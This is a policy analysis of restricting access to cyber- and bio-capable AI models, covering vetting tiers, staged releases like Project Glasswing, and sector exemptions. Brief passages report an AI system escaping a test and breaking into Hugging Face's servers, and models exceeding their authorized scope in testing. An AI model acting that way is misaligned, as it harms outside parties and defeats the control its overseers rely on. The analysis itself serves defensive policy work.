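OpenAI's filters were not necessarily weak. A request has to pass both the filters and the model's trained refusals, and the filters may have been blocking the same requests that Sol would have refused. The balance between filters and refusals can also differ between models. With Blue, Astra went from completing almost no exploit-writing tasks to completing most, which is closer to the pattern for Opus 5.5. Since OpenAI used different tests for Astra and Sol, the figures do not show whether it trained Astra to refuse less.

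A developer can set filters account by account, serve every tier from one model and change a member's permissions immediately. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a developer that relies on them needs a separate model for the users it trusts most, such as OpenAI's Red. But those refusals still work when a filter fails or a thief takes over a less trusted account. Someone who stole a Blue account could get past the filters on Sol, but the model would still decline nearly all requests of the kind in OpenAI's test.

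The specialized model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Most security teams might therefore do better with Sol unless its refusals interfere with their work.

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own products. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* stresses that Anthropic's results come from an internal evaluation, not an independent audit. In June, The Next Web reported that researchers still lacked the access needed to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The samples are also small. Five attempts at each of 10 challenges are less informative than 50 separate challenges, and all four successes with Defense Access could have come from a single challenge. The figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic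 counted completed operations and OpenAI counted requests answered.

These tests also don't measure how often the safeguards interrupt permitted work, which is the error defenders care about most. Anthropic warns members to expect such interruptions at every tier, but the trials consisted of attacks, which Anthropic wanted Defense Access to block.

### Vetting users of biological tools

Approval for security work does not carry over to biology, since Anthropic's program adjusts only its cyber safeguards. For AI tools trained on biological data, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which any developer could adopt. The checks it requires depend on how much a tool could help someone cause harm and on whether the user receives a copy of the tool.

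| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Covers genes or proteins from many forms of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
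| 4: high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

At each level above the first, a hosted tool requires less proof than a downloadable one, because the host keeps control of it.

The developer identifies a legitimate user by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, it also confirms identity more firmly with a call or government ID, and looks for a connection to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, it checks grant documents or the institution's oversight arrangements, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. The project check is better evidence of intent than most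 of what the cybersecurity schemes collect because it concerns the work itself, but it takes much more staff time.

Companies that make DNA to order already apply similar checks, and for dangerous sequences they often also request signed approval from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello argue that lighter checks are justified for software because it produces designs, not physical material. They would add oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

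Deciding a tool's level is harder than applying the table. Developers consider how someone could misuse the tool, then treat new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms as reasons for a higher rating. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no settled method for assigning levels. Two laboratories could therefore rate similar tools differently, and what an attacker could obtain would depend largely on the more lenient rating.

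OpenAI also restricts access to its life-sciences model, GPT‑Rosalind. Under the NTI framework, a hosted tool needs user checks only at levels 3 and 4, so a company that restricts such a model is in effect treating it as medium or high risk. The comparison is rough because the framework rates specialized tools individually, and a company may also restrict a model for commercial reasons. A company following the framework would also have to apply transparent criteria consistently, so that a small laboratory could find out how to qualify.

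### The cost of a stricter check

Every vetting scheme can admit malicious applicants and reject legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones would admit 2 malicious applicants and turn away 499 legitimate ones.

As intended, the check reduces the share of malicious users from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 admitted members. But only 18 of the 517 people it rejects are malicious, because legitimate applicants so outnumber malicious ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the rejections. A company that takes each rejection as a sign of bad intent will therefore usually be wrong.

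Now suppose that a stricter check, perhaps with more certificates and longer interviews, stops 95% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 15% of legitimate ones:

| | First check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants admitted | 2 | 1 |
| Legitimate applicants rejected | 499 | 1,497 |

The first check turns away about 28 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. The stricter check stops one more malicious applicant but turns away another 998 legitimate ones, so it is worth adopting only if the harm that one person would do outweighs the benefit those 998 would get from access. That could be true for help with a pandemic virus and false for help with analysing malware.

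A second tier reduces the harm to legitimate users who are wrongly rejected. Suppose everyone takes the first check, and only people who want more dangerous capabilities take a second. If 400 legitimate members and the 2 remaining malicious ones apply for the upper tier, a check that stops one of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 15% of the legitimate ones turns away 60 legitimate people, who keep their lower-tier access. Anthropic has a similar rule that gives upper-tier applicants a lower tier they qualify for while the review continues.

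Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which also changes the result. If chance alone determined each outcome and everyone rejected reapplied once, the first check would end up rejecting about 25 legitimate applicants instead of 499 and admitting about 4 malicious ones instead of 2. Real errors are less random, because an honest tester who lacks a certificate this week will probably still lack it next week, and an attacker may learn from a refusal what to forge.

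Real data on the share of vetting applicants who are malicious are hard to find. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which are only some of its bans. These bans confirm that attackers use the service, but they can't be used to work out how common attackers are among applicants, since many would never apply.

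### Three objections

Critics say that credentials favour large institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that in their own field, measures of legitimacy often work against newer and poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South. The cybersecurity schemes have the same problem. An excellent tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, and a small firm without an established credential needs a second certified tester. Other obstacles have nothing to do with the applicant's record, so more paperwork will not remove them. The possible grounds for refusal in the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included the legal environment in which an organization operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

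One answer is to accept more kinds of proof. Researchers can earn public credit for finding a flaw without having a prestigious employer, and Anthropic already accepts such credit as proof from testing firms. In biology, Carter and Butchello would let a reviewer accept a reasonable explanation in place of the usual documents, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person involved in that judgement rather than only automated checks. This helps honest outsiders, but it also makes it easier for persuasive liars to get access. Another answer is to provide results without access to the model. A small hospital can hire a firm that uses Claude and receive a list of repairs without proving that it employs penetration testers. This works for organizations that want their systems fixed, but it does little for independent researchers whose work is experimenting with the model.

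Another objection is that vetted accounts can be stolen, which gives the thief the owner's permissions. Physical security keys and phishing-resistant sign-in make theft harder, and an access key that expires within seven days is less useful to a thief. Company devices and controls on outbound traffic limit what the thief can do next. None of these controls stops a legitimate user who decides to misuse the model. Background checks help somewhat, but the employer is responsible for them, and Anthropic relies on the employer's attestation.

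Limiting the number of seats per organization reduces the risk that an approved user will misuse the access or lose control of the account. If one approved user in a thousand did either, an organization with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one case, and an organization with 25 would have about a 2.5% chance. Once someone is misusing an account, the developer depends on monitoring to notice.

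The third objection is that users cannot appeal the companies' decisions. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again, which helps if they have better documents but gives them no way to contest the first decision. OpenAI does not promise approval even to customers who have signed a contract. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, although some other federal agencies were using it. This does not prove that Anthropic refused the agency, but it does show that a private list of users can leave out a body with an obvious defensive role.

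Companies can reasonably argue that they must be able to cut off a member attacking a live system before holding a hearing, and that explaining exactly how they detected the attack would help the next attacker. Neither argument justifies denying a rejected applicant an appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues include deadlines and a right of appeal in their proposal for pathogen data, and access tiers could have the same. A rejected applicant would learn which requirement it had failed, and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision would reconsider the case by a fixed date. A suspended member would get a review after losing access, and the company could withhold details of how it detects misuse.

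## Releasing a model in stages

Besides vetting who may use a dual-use capability, a developer can stage when different users get it. A developer that gives defenders early access to a model hopes they will repair their software before attackers get a comparable capability.

### What a stage needs

Each stage needs a group to admit, a purpose, a condition for moving on, a condition for moving back, and a date by which someone must decide. The purpose shapes the rest. If the purpose is for defenders to repair widely used software, its maintainers should get access first, and the developer should move on once they have repaired enough of it. If the purpose is to test safeguards, the group should include people who are good at breaking them, and the condition for moving on should depend on how often they succeed.

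A developer can return a model to a more restricted stage only while it hosts the model. Grounds for doing so might include a reliable way around the filters, or a model that attacks systems its user never named. These grounds are easier to write down in advance, because once customers depend on a model, the company deciding whether to withdraw it would lose money by doing so. Setting a date for reconsidering the restriction protects everyone still waiting for access, because without one the restriction continues by default and nobody has to defend it.

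A developer can set the dates of its stages in advance or begin each stage when the evidence supports it. OpenAI released successive versions of GPT-2 roughly three months apart, although it also studied misuse in between. Fixed dates let a hospital plan for access and keep the developer from postponing it indefinitely, but the next stage begins even if the safeguards don't work. Waiting for evidence avoids that problem, but somebody, usually the developer, has to judge the evidence, and some of it is weak. For example, there may be no reports of misuse in the first stage because nobody detected it.

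A staged release can set a fixed date on which a named official reviews the evidence and must open the next stage, withdraw the model, or extend the current stage for a set period and publish the reasons. The evidence should include whether comparable models are available elsewhere, since a restriction protects less once anyone can download one.

### Project Glasswing

The fullest example so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and browser. The launch terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cover some of the five elements better than others:

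| Element | Glasswing at launch |
|---|---|
| Entry group | Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software |
| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws in the partners' own software and in open-source software |
| Condition for moving on | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs of such models |
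| Condition for moving back | None |
| Date for a decision | None, but a public report due within 90 days |

The stage was meant to allow for repairs, but the condition for moving to the next one concerned safeguards, so Anthropic could meet it with most of the repairs unfinished. Moving on then is defensible if the safeguards are good, because attackers would gain little from the model. But it does not protect unrepaired software against another company's model.

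On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release.

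Later that month it released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes as its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Fable 5 blocks dual-use security work. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and Fable 5 appears to have gained strength by giving up precision, at least for security work. Since Anthropic had published no pass mark, outsiders could not tell whether it had met its condition or relaxed it. (A US government order then suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart.)

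In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5 by limiting what each received. From August 21, companies with an enterprise plan could scan their own code with the model through a product called Claude Security. According to Anthropic, customers get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs but cannot prompt Mythos 5 through the scan, and a person must approve every repair. Anthropic also began working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their tools.

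On October 6, six months after Glasswing launched, Anthropic merged it into its Cyber Verification Program, turning a temporary stage into permanent tiers. Security teams could now apply through a general process, but Anthropic set no end date for the remaining restrictions.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the broadcaster CNA, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. Raters classed more than 33,000 as critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the "true impact" to be at least five times higher. The surveyed total is better evidence than Anthropic's estimate, because the partners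 that answered may have found more flaws than the rest. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had complained in June that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

The October totals also don't show how many of the 129,000 discovered flaws the partners have since fixed. Some individual results are known. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

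For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a security mailing list in May, which makes a comparison possible:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
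| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. This estimate overstates the time needed, because the backlog includes false alarms and flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix. But it leaves out the time users take to install repairs, because a flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a repair.

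The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, and compared them with all 37,966 candidate flaws. That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidates, so maintainers could not have known to fix them. The ledger also seems out of date, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

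VulnCheck's figures on duplicates are harder to dismiss. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, about 1,650 are duplicates. VulnCheck attributes them to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, people without the restricted model could have found a good part of what it found, and perhaps attackers could have too.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This could mean that most are of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time. The figure isn't enough to tell which, because flaws with public entries tend to be ones that someone has already repaired.

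Most of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without that review, so the maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he had analysed 34 of them by early November, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which suggests that waiting for someone's attention takes longer than the repair.

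Smaller campaigns have led to fixes for a larger share of the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four flaws, and how CERT Polska, the Polish incident-response team, helped find six in a router operating system. The software's developers have released fixes in both cases. However, OpenAI chose these examples, and ten flaws are much easier to follow up than five thousand.

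### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the functions of a single model in separate stages. On August 7, 2026, it warned that it could not rule out GPT‑6 Astra reaching a Critical rating, and paused some work on the model. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected organizations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, dates the pause to a month before the release.

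OpenAI therefore made Astra's general functions widely available and kept the model's advanced security functions for a small group of testers. This method suits a model that most customers want for ordinary work, since they don't have to wait for a debate about exploits to end. It also makes everyone outside the small group dependent on filters from the first day.

In November, OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for security work. OpenAI also rates this version Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier got it first, with the rest of that tier to follow. GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting a specified flaw, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. In another test, it went beyond its authorized scope in 0.07% of runs,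 compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

Those numbers are useful for deciding when to widen access, because they measure what the model can do to a target and whether it keeps to the right one. A developer could require the scope figure to stay below a published limit before admitting the next group. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited.

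The larger group of vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, has waited longer. OpenAI has given Blue members no condition or date for extending their permissions to Astra. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the guardrails from open-weight models. The strength of that complaint depends on how capable those models are.

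A newer model can also make a release stage outdated. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on its hardest simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT‑6 Astra completed the attack in all 11 uninterrupted runs and GPT‑6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT‑5.6 Sol never completed it. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than the Institute intended, so the results don't show that they could have broken in. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with the older Astra to $168 with the newer one. OpenAI placed both Astra models in the same tier, but a rule that names one model would not cover its cheaper successor, so the conditions for release should refer to tested abilities.

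### How much time a restricted stage buys

A restricted stage helps defenders only until attackers can freely get a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

The time a defender has to spare is:

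margin = *L* − *D* − *F* − *R*

Here *L* is the time from when defenders first use the closed model to when an equivalent becomes freely available. *D* is how long a particular defender waits for access, *F* is how long it takes to find the flaws, and *R* is how long it takes to fix them and install the repairs.

Take a defender that gets access on the first day, needs one month to find its flaws and needs three to repair them. These times are invented. With a lag of four months, the defender finishes just as the free equivalent arrives and has no margin. With a lag of seven months, it has three months to spare. For defenders that joined Glasswing or its successors later, the same assumptions give:

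| Access from | Wait (*D*) | Margin with a four-month lag | Margin with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| June | 2 months | −2 months | 1 month |
| August | 4.5 months | −4.5 months | −1.5 months |
| October | 6 months | −6 months | −3 months |

A negative margin means attackers can use a comparable model before the repairs are complete. Access still helps in that case, because the defender finishes sooner than it would have without the model, but the defender no longer has a head start. The wait for access matters as much as anything the defender does afterwards, because an extra month of vetting reduces the margin by a month.

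If the estimated lags applied exactly to Mythos Preview, free equivalents would have arrived between August and November 2026. But the general lag between models isn't enough to predict when a particular ability will arrive, and an unusually large advance may take longer to match. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. Counted from April, that is a lag of about 8 to 14 months, which would give even the October group a margin of minus two to plus four months. Planners should use the shorter estimates because defenders lose little by finishing early.

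Real repairs can take longer than the example's three months. Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* (2025) reports data from the testing company Cobalt, whose customers resolved only 48% of findings. They took a median of 67 days to resolve those, but about 85% of all findings were still open after a month, 60% after a year and 45% after five years. If unresolved findings are included, the typical repair time is between one and five years. Customers resolved 69% of serious findings, though the largest organizations took 61 days and the smallest 27. The same data, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Organizations Found to Address Only 21% of GenAI-Related Vulnerabilities*, show that utilities, healthcare and manufacturing were among the slowest, which is a reason to consider giving them early access.

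Several other things shorten the margin:

- **Disclosure.** By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Users who have not updated by then are exposed even to attackers without a powerful model. A patch also tells a skilled attacker where the flaw was.
- **Early news of the capability.** Rivals that know something is possible have a reason to pursue it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that a draft blog post describing Mythos became public by accident in March, before the first stage had officially begun.
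- **Theft or leakage of the weights.** This ends the lag at once for whoever obtains them.

Better scanning adds little. If the defender in the example halves the month it spends finding flaws, it gains two weeks, but it would gain six by halving the repair time.

### How staging goes wrong

A stage will never end if the developer waits until no serious software flaws remain. After Mozilla had fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. A workable condition would cover a fixed list of flaws. For example, the stage could end once fixes have been released and installed for 90% of the serious flaws reported by a given day.

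Developers may also have little reason to end a stage that earns them money. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for later use of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners benefit too, since many compete with companies that were not invited. Both facts are reasons for someone outside the arrangement to review each extension, though neither shows that Anthropic prolonged the restriction for money.

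Competition pushes developers to release sooner. A developer that waits loses customers to one that doesn't, and a rival's release without safeguards removes much of the benefit of waiting. OpenAI began the rollout less than four weeks after its warning about Astra. It tightened its controls meanwhile, but outsiders can't tell whether the controls or the market determined the date. A published condition for release would help, since a company that skipped it would have to do so openly. Conditions shared across companies would help more. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work, though a developer that publishes its weights could still ignore that body.

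A stage can also find more flaws than defenders can repair. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if someone steals it, and every false report takes time away from real repairs. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it announced $35 million in Claude usage credits for open-source security, but the credits don't pay for maintainers' time. Claude can write patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them.

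The remedy is to make repair capacity a condition of access. Before scanning, a partner would name the people who will handle its findings, and the developer would pause scans of any project whose backlog of serious flaws exceeded an agreed limit. Some flaws would stay undiscovered for longer, and an attacker might find one first. That risk is worth taking where maintainers are already overwhelmed, because another unread report would not protect anyone. The limit can be much higher for a company with staff ready to fix its own code.

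## Priority and exemptions for sectors

Some organizations under an access regime will ask for special treatment. A hospital may want access before other users. A small developer may want to be excused from testing its models or vetting its users. An army may want the rules not to apply to it, and a company under attack may need access to a higher tier within hours. People call all of these requests exemptions, but they have different justifications and put different people at risk.

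### Four kinds of exemption

Priority gives a sector earlier or fuller access than other users get. It is justified when an attack on one organization would hurt many people outside it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Priority puts organizations outside the favored sectors at risk because they wait longer for access. It also puts everyone at risk because a thief may take over the account of a favored organization with weak security.

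Exempting some developers is usually justified by cost, since a vetting department is a much heavier burden for a company of ten people than for OpenAI. California's SB 53 exempts developers that train only smaller models by leaving those models out of its definition of a frontier model. Such exemptions put the public at risk because a small developer can still build a dangerous model, particularly in biology. An exemption based on size should therefore end when a model shows a restricted capability in tests. It can also be partial, so that a small company skips the annual report but still checks who gets exploits.

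National security agencies want more than priority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They have good reasons for this, since a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier may switch off, and some missions are too secret to explain to a company's reviewer. But a developer can't enforce its access tiers if it can't withdraw access.

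The people these agencies watch or target bear the risk, and they will rarely know that anyone used a model. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible, but it gives nobody a right to enforce those limits in court, and some of the guidance is classified. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Anthropic, by contrast, is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capability. A statute can exclude military use entirely, as the EU's AI Act does. A narrower exclusion would exempt classified work from the developer's review but subject it to review by an inspector general or a court.

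Emergency access is justified when waiting would do more harm than an occasional mistaken approval. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's responders first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because investigating an attack means submitting the attacker's commands and exploits. The responders instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days.

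Ondrejka wants emergency onboarding for major incidents, and acknowledges a commercial interest because his company sells software to military commands. The case for it is strong, since even the two-day target for Anthropic's lowest tier is slow during a break-in. But nobody should trust an organization's accounts just after a break-in, because the intruder might request emergency access in the victim's name. A safer design would enroll organizations in advance, confirm each emergency by phone with a named person, and allow access only on devices the intruder has not touched.

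### The case for differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has made the fullest argument for favoring defenders. Its strategy, differential access, is to shape who can use AI for cybersecurity so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* argues that attackers face fewer legal and operational constraints, so they may adopt a model faster than a hospital or government agency can. Denying everyone access would not solve this, because attackers can steal a model or use an open-weight one. IAPS therefore wants developers to ask both what an attacker could do with a capability and which defenders could use it well.

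It proposes three categories of access:

- **Promote access**, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them widely and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage access**, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives chosen defenders priority.
- **Deny by default**, for capabilities comparable to those of a nation-state. Only a select few defenders get them.

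Which defenders get access first depends on what the model can do, what the developer wants to achieve, how much depends on each defender, and how securely that defender can use the model. The maker of a major operating system comes first because a great deal depends on it and it can use the model securely. Many utilities are just as important but lack the staff to use a powerful model safely, so they need support or a supplier that can use it for them. Skilled independent researchers come later and would be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more dangerous.

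*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes two ways to rank defenders. A developer can start with those that reach the most people, such as security providers with many customers, or with those whose failure would do the most damage. The paper also considers recovery time, since a well-protected power grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

IAPS also wants governments to test models' cyber capabilities, fund defensive research, write guidance on access controls, give developers incentives to serve important defenders, and help operators adopt the tools through grants, training and direct services. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt go further in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, written after they had seen the first company programs. They want federal officials to negotiate agreements that guarantee priority agencies, contractors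 and infrastructure operators access to current and future models. The agreements would cover cheaper models too, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. The paper also calls for agencies to repair the software that the government maintains, which Glasswing's partners do not cover.

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, objects that restrictions slow defenders more than attackers. She points to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects the person using it, while an exploit can harm somebody else. Baloo also accepts that restrictions can reduce how many people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Her argument is strongest where attackers already have a comparable open-weight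 model, and in that case IAPS would also tend to promote access.

Her second objection is harder to answer. Small firms and public bodies could use AI to make up for the experts they can't hire, so a rule that favors organizations with strong security teams withholds AI from those with the most to gain. IAPS's criteria do have this effect. IAPS proposes to reach small organizations through providers, but Ee and Kraprayoon concede that security vendors have little incentive to build products for such a small and fragmented market. That is a good reason to fund these products with public money, because changing the access rules won't create them.

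### Sector or function

Under a sector rule, access depends on an applicant's industry, while under a function rule it depends on the work the applicant will do with the model. Anthropic seems to have started with a sector rule and then moved to a function rule. In June 2026 it brought power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organizations into Glasswing. In October, when it introduced its present tiers, it said that running critical infrastructure "doesn’t by itself qualify organizations for Specialized Access", its highest tier.

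Anthropic's reasons make the two decisions easier to reconcile. In June, it chose organizations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and many were vendors whose software others rely on. Anthropic didn't name them, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who said that two were Netskope and Rubrik, which specialize in cloud security and data management. The sectors helped Anthropic find such organizations, but being in one of those sectors was not enough to be chosen.

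The October tiers set permissions, and Defense Access already covers the work of most of a water company's security staff, such as investigating alerts. Giving every utility Specialized Access, which is for authorized attacks on critical systems, would create many more accounts worth stealing, and most of their owners would have no use for the extra permissions. Anthropic still lets an operator with its own red team cite a sector security obligation as proof of a security program, and requires the operator to supply its listing in the sector's registry.

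Under a sector rule, a reviewer can check a registry in minutes, applicants can predict the result, and a legislature can write the rule without understanding penetration testing. A function rule takes longer to apply and relies on applicants' descriptions of their own work. A sensible combination would use the sector to decide who gets reviewed and helped first, and the function to decide what each user may do.

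### A hospital, its contractor and a university laboratory

Suppose three organizations apply for a tier that allows writing exploits. A regional hospital has three IT staff, who install updates but never test systems by attacking them. Its security contractor, an accredited firm, tests the hospital's network and also works for several banks. A university laboratory buys infusion pumps and looks for flaws that could let someone change a patient's dose.

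Any healthcare provider qualifies under the sector rule. The function rule, modeled on Anthropic's Red Team Access, admits organizations that can prove they test systems with the owner's permission.

| Applicant | Sector rule | Function rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Wrongly let in, because nobody there would use the tier and a thief could | Correctly refused, but can have a defensive tier |
| Contractor | Wrongly left out, because it is a security firm | Correctly let in, with separate approval for client work |
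| Laboratory | Wrongly left out, because it belongs to a university | Probably left out, because its paperwork doesn't fit |

The sector rule gives the wrong result for all three. Its drafters might try to fix this by adding organizations that "support" healthcare. The contractor would then qualify, but so would a billing company, and the contractor could also use its new permissions on the banks' systems. If the university also ran a teaching hospital, the laboratory might qualify, along with every other department.

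The function rule is better but still doesn't work for the laboratory. Anthropic lets universities apply as organizations and lists offensive security researchers among those who should have Red Team Access. But it asks for evidence suited to companies' own red teams, testing firms and government teams, and a laboratory that tests pumps on a bench doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. A research category would fix this by asking applicants to show that they own the devices, have published earlier findings and will report flaws to the manufacturer.

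Refusing the hospital access is correct, but does nothing to protect it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reports that rural hospitals' limited technology, staff and money make it harder for them to defend themselves. Ransomware gangs know that small providers have this problem, according to the head of the health sector's information-sharing group, quoted in Health-ISAC's *Are Efforts to Help Secure Rural Hospitals Doing Any Good?* The contractor can test the hospital's network and recommend repairs, but Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a hospital runs all day and can't stop its machines for every patch. The hospital may therefore need advice on other protections, such as disconnecting a vulnerable device from the wider network.

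### How exemptions fail, and how to draft them

A definition may cover too many organizations. Ee and Kraprayoon note that "critical infrastructure" in the United States includes commercial facilities such as shopping malls. They suggest starting from the federal list of National Critical Functions, which includes supplying water and transmitting electricity. A drafter can narrow the exemption further by applying it to systems instead of companies. For example, an exemption for "systems whose failure would interrupt a listed function" would cover a hospital's patient monitors but not its gift shop's website.

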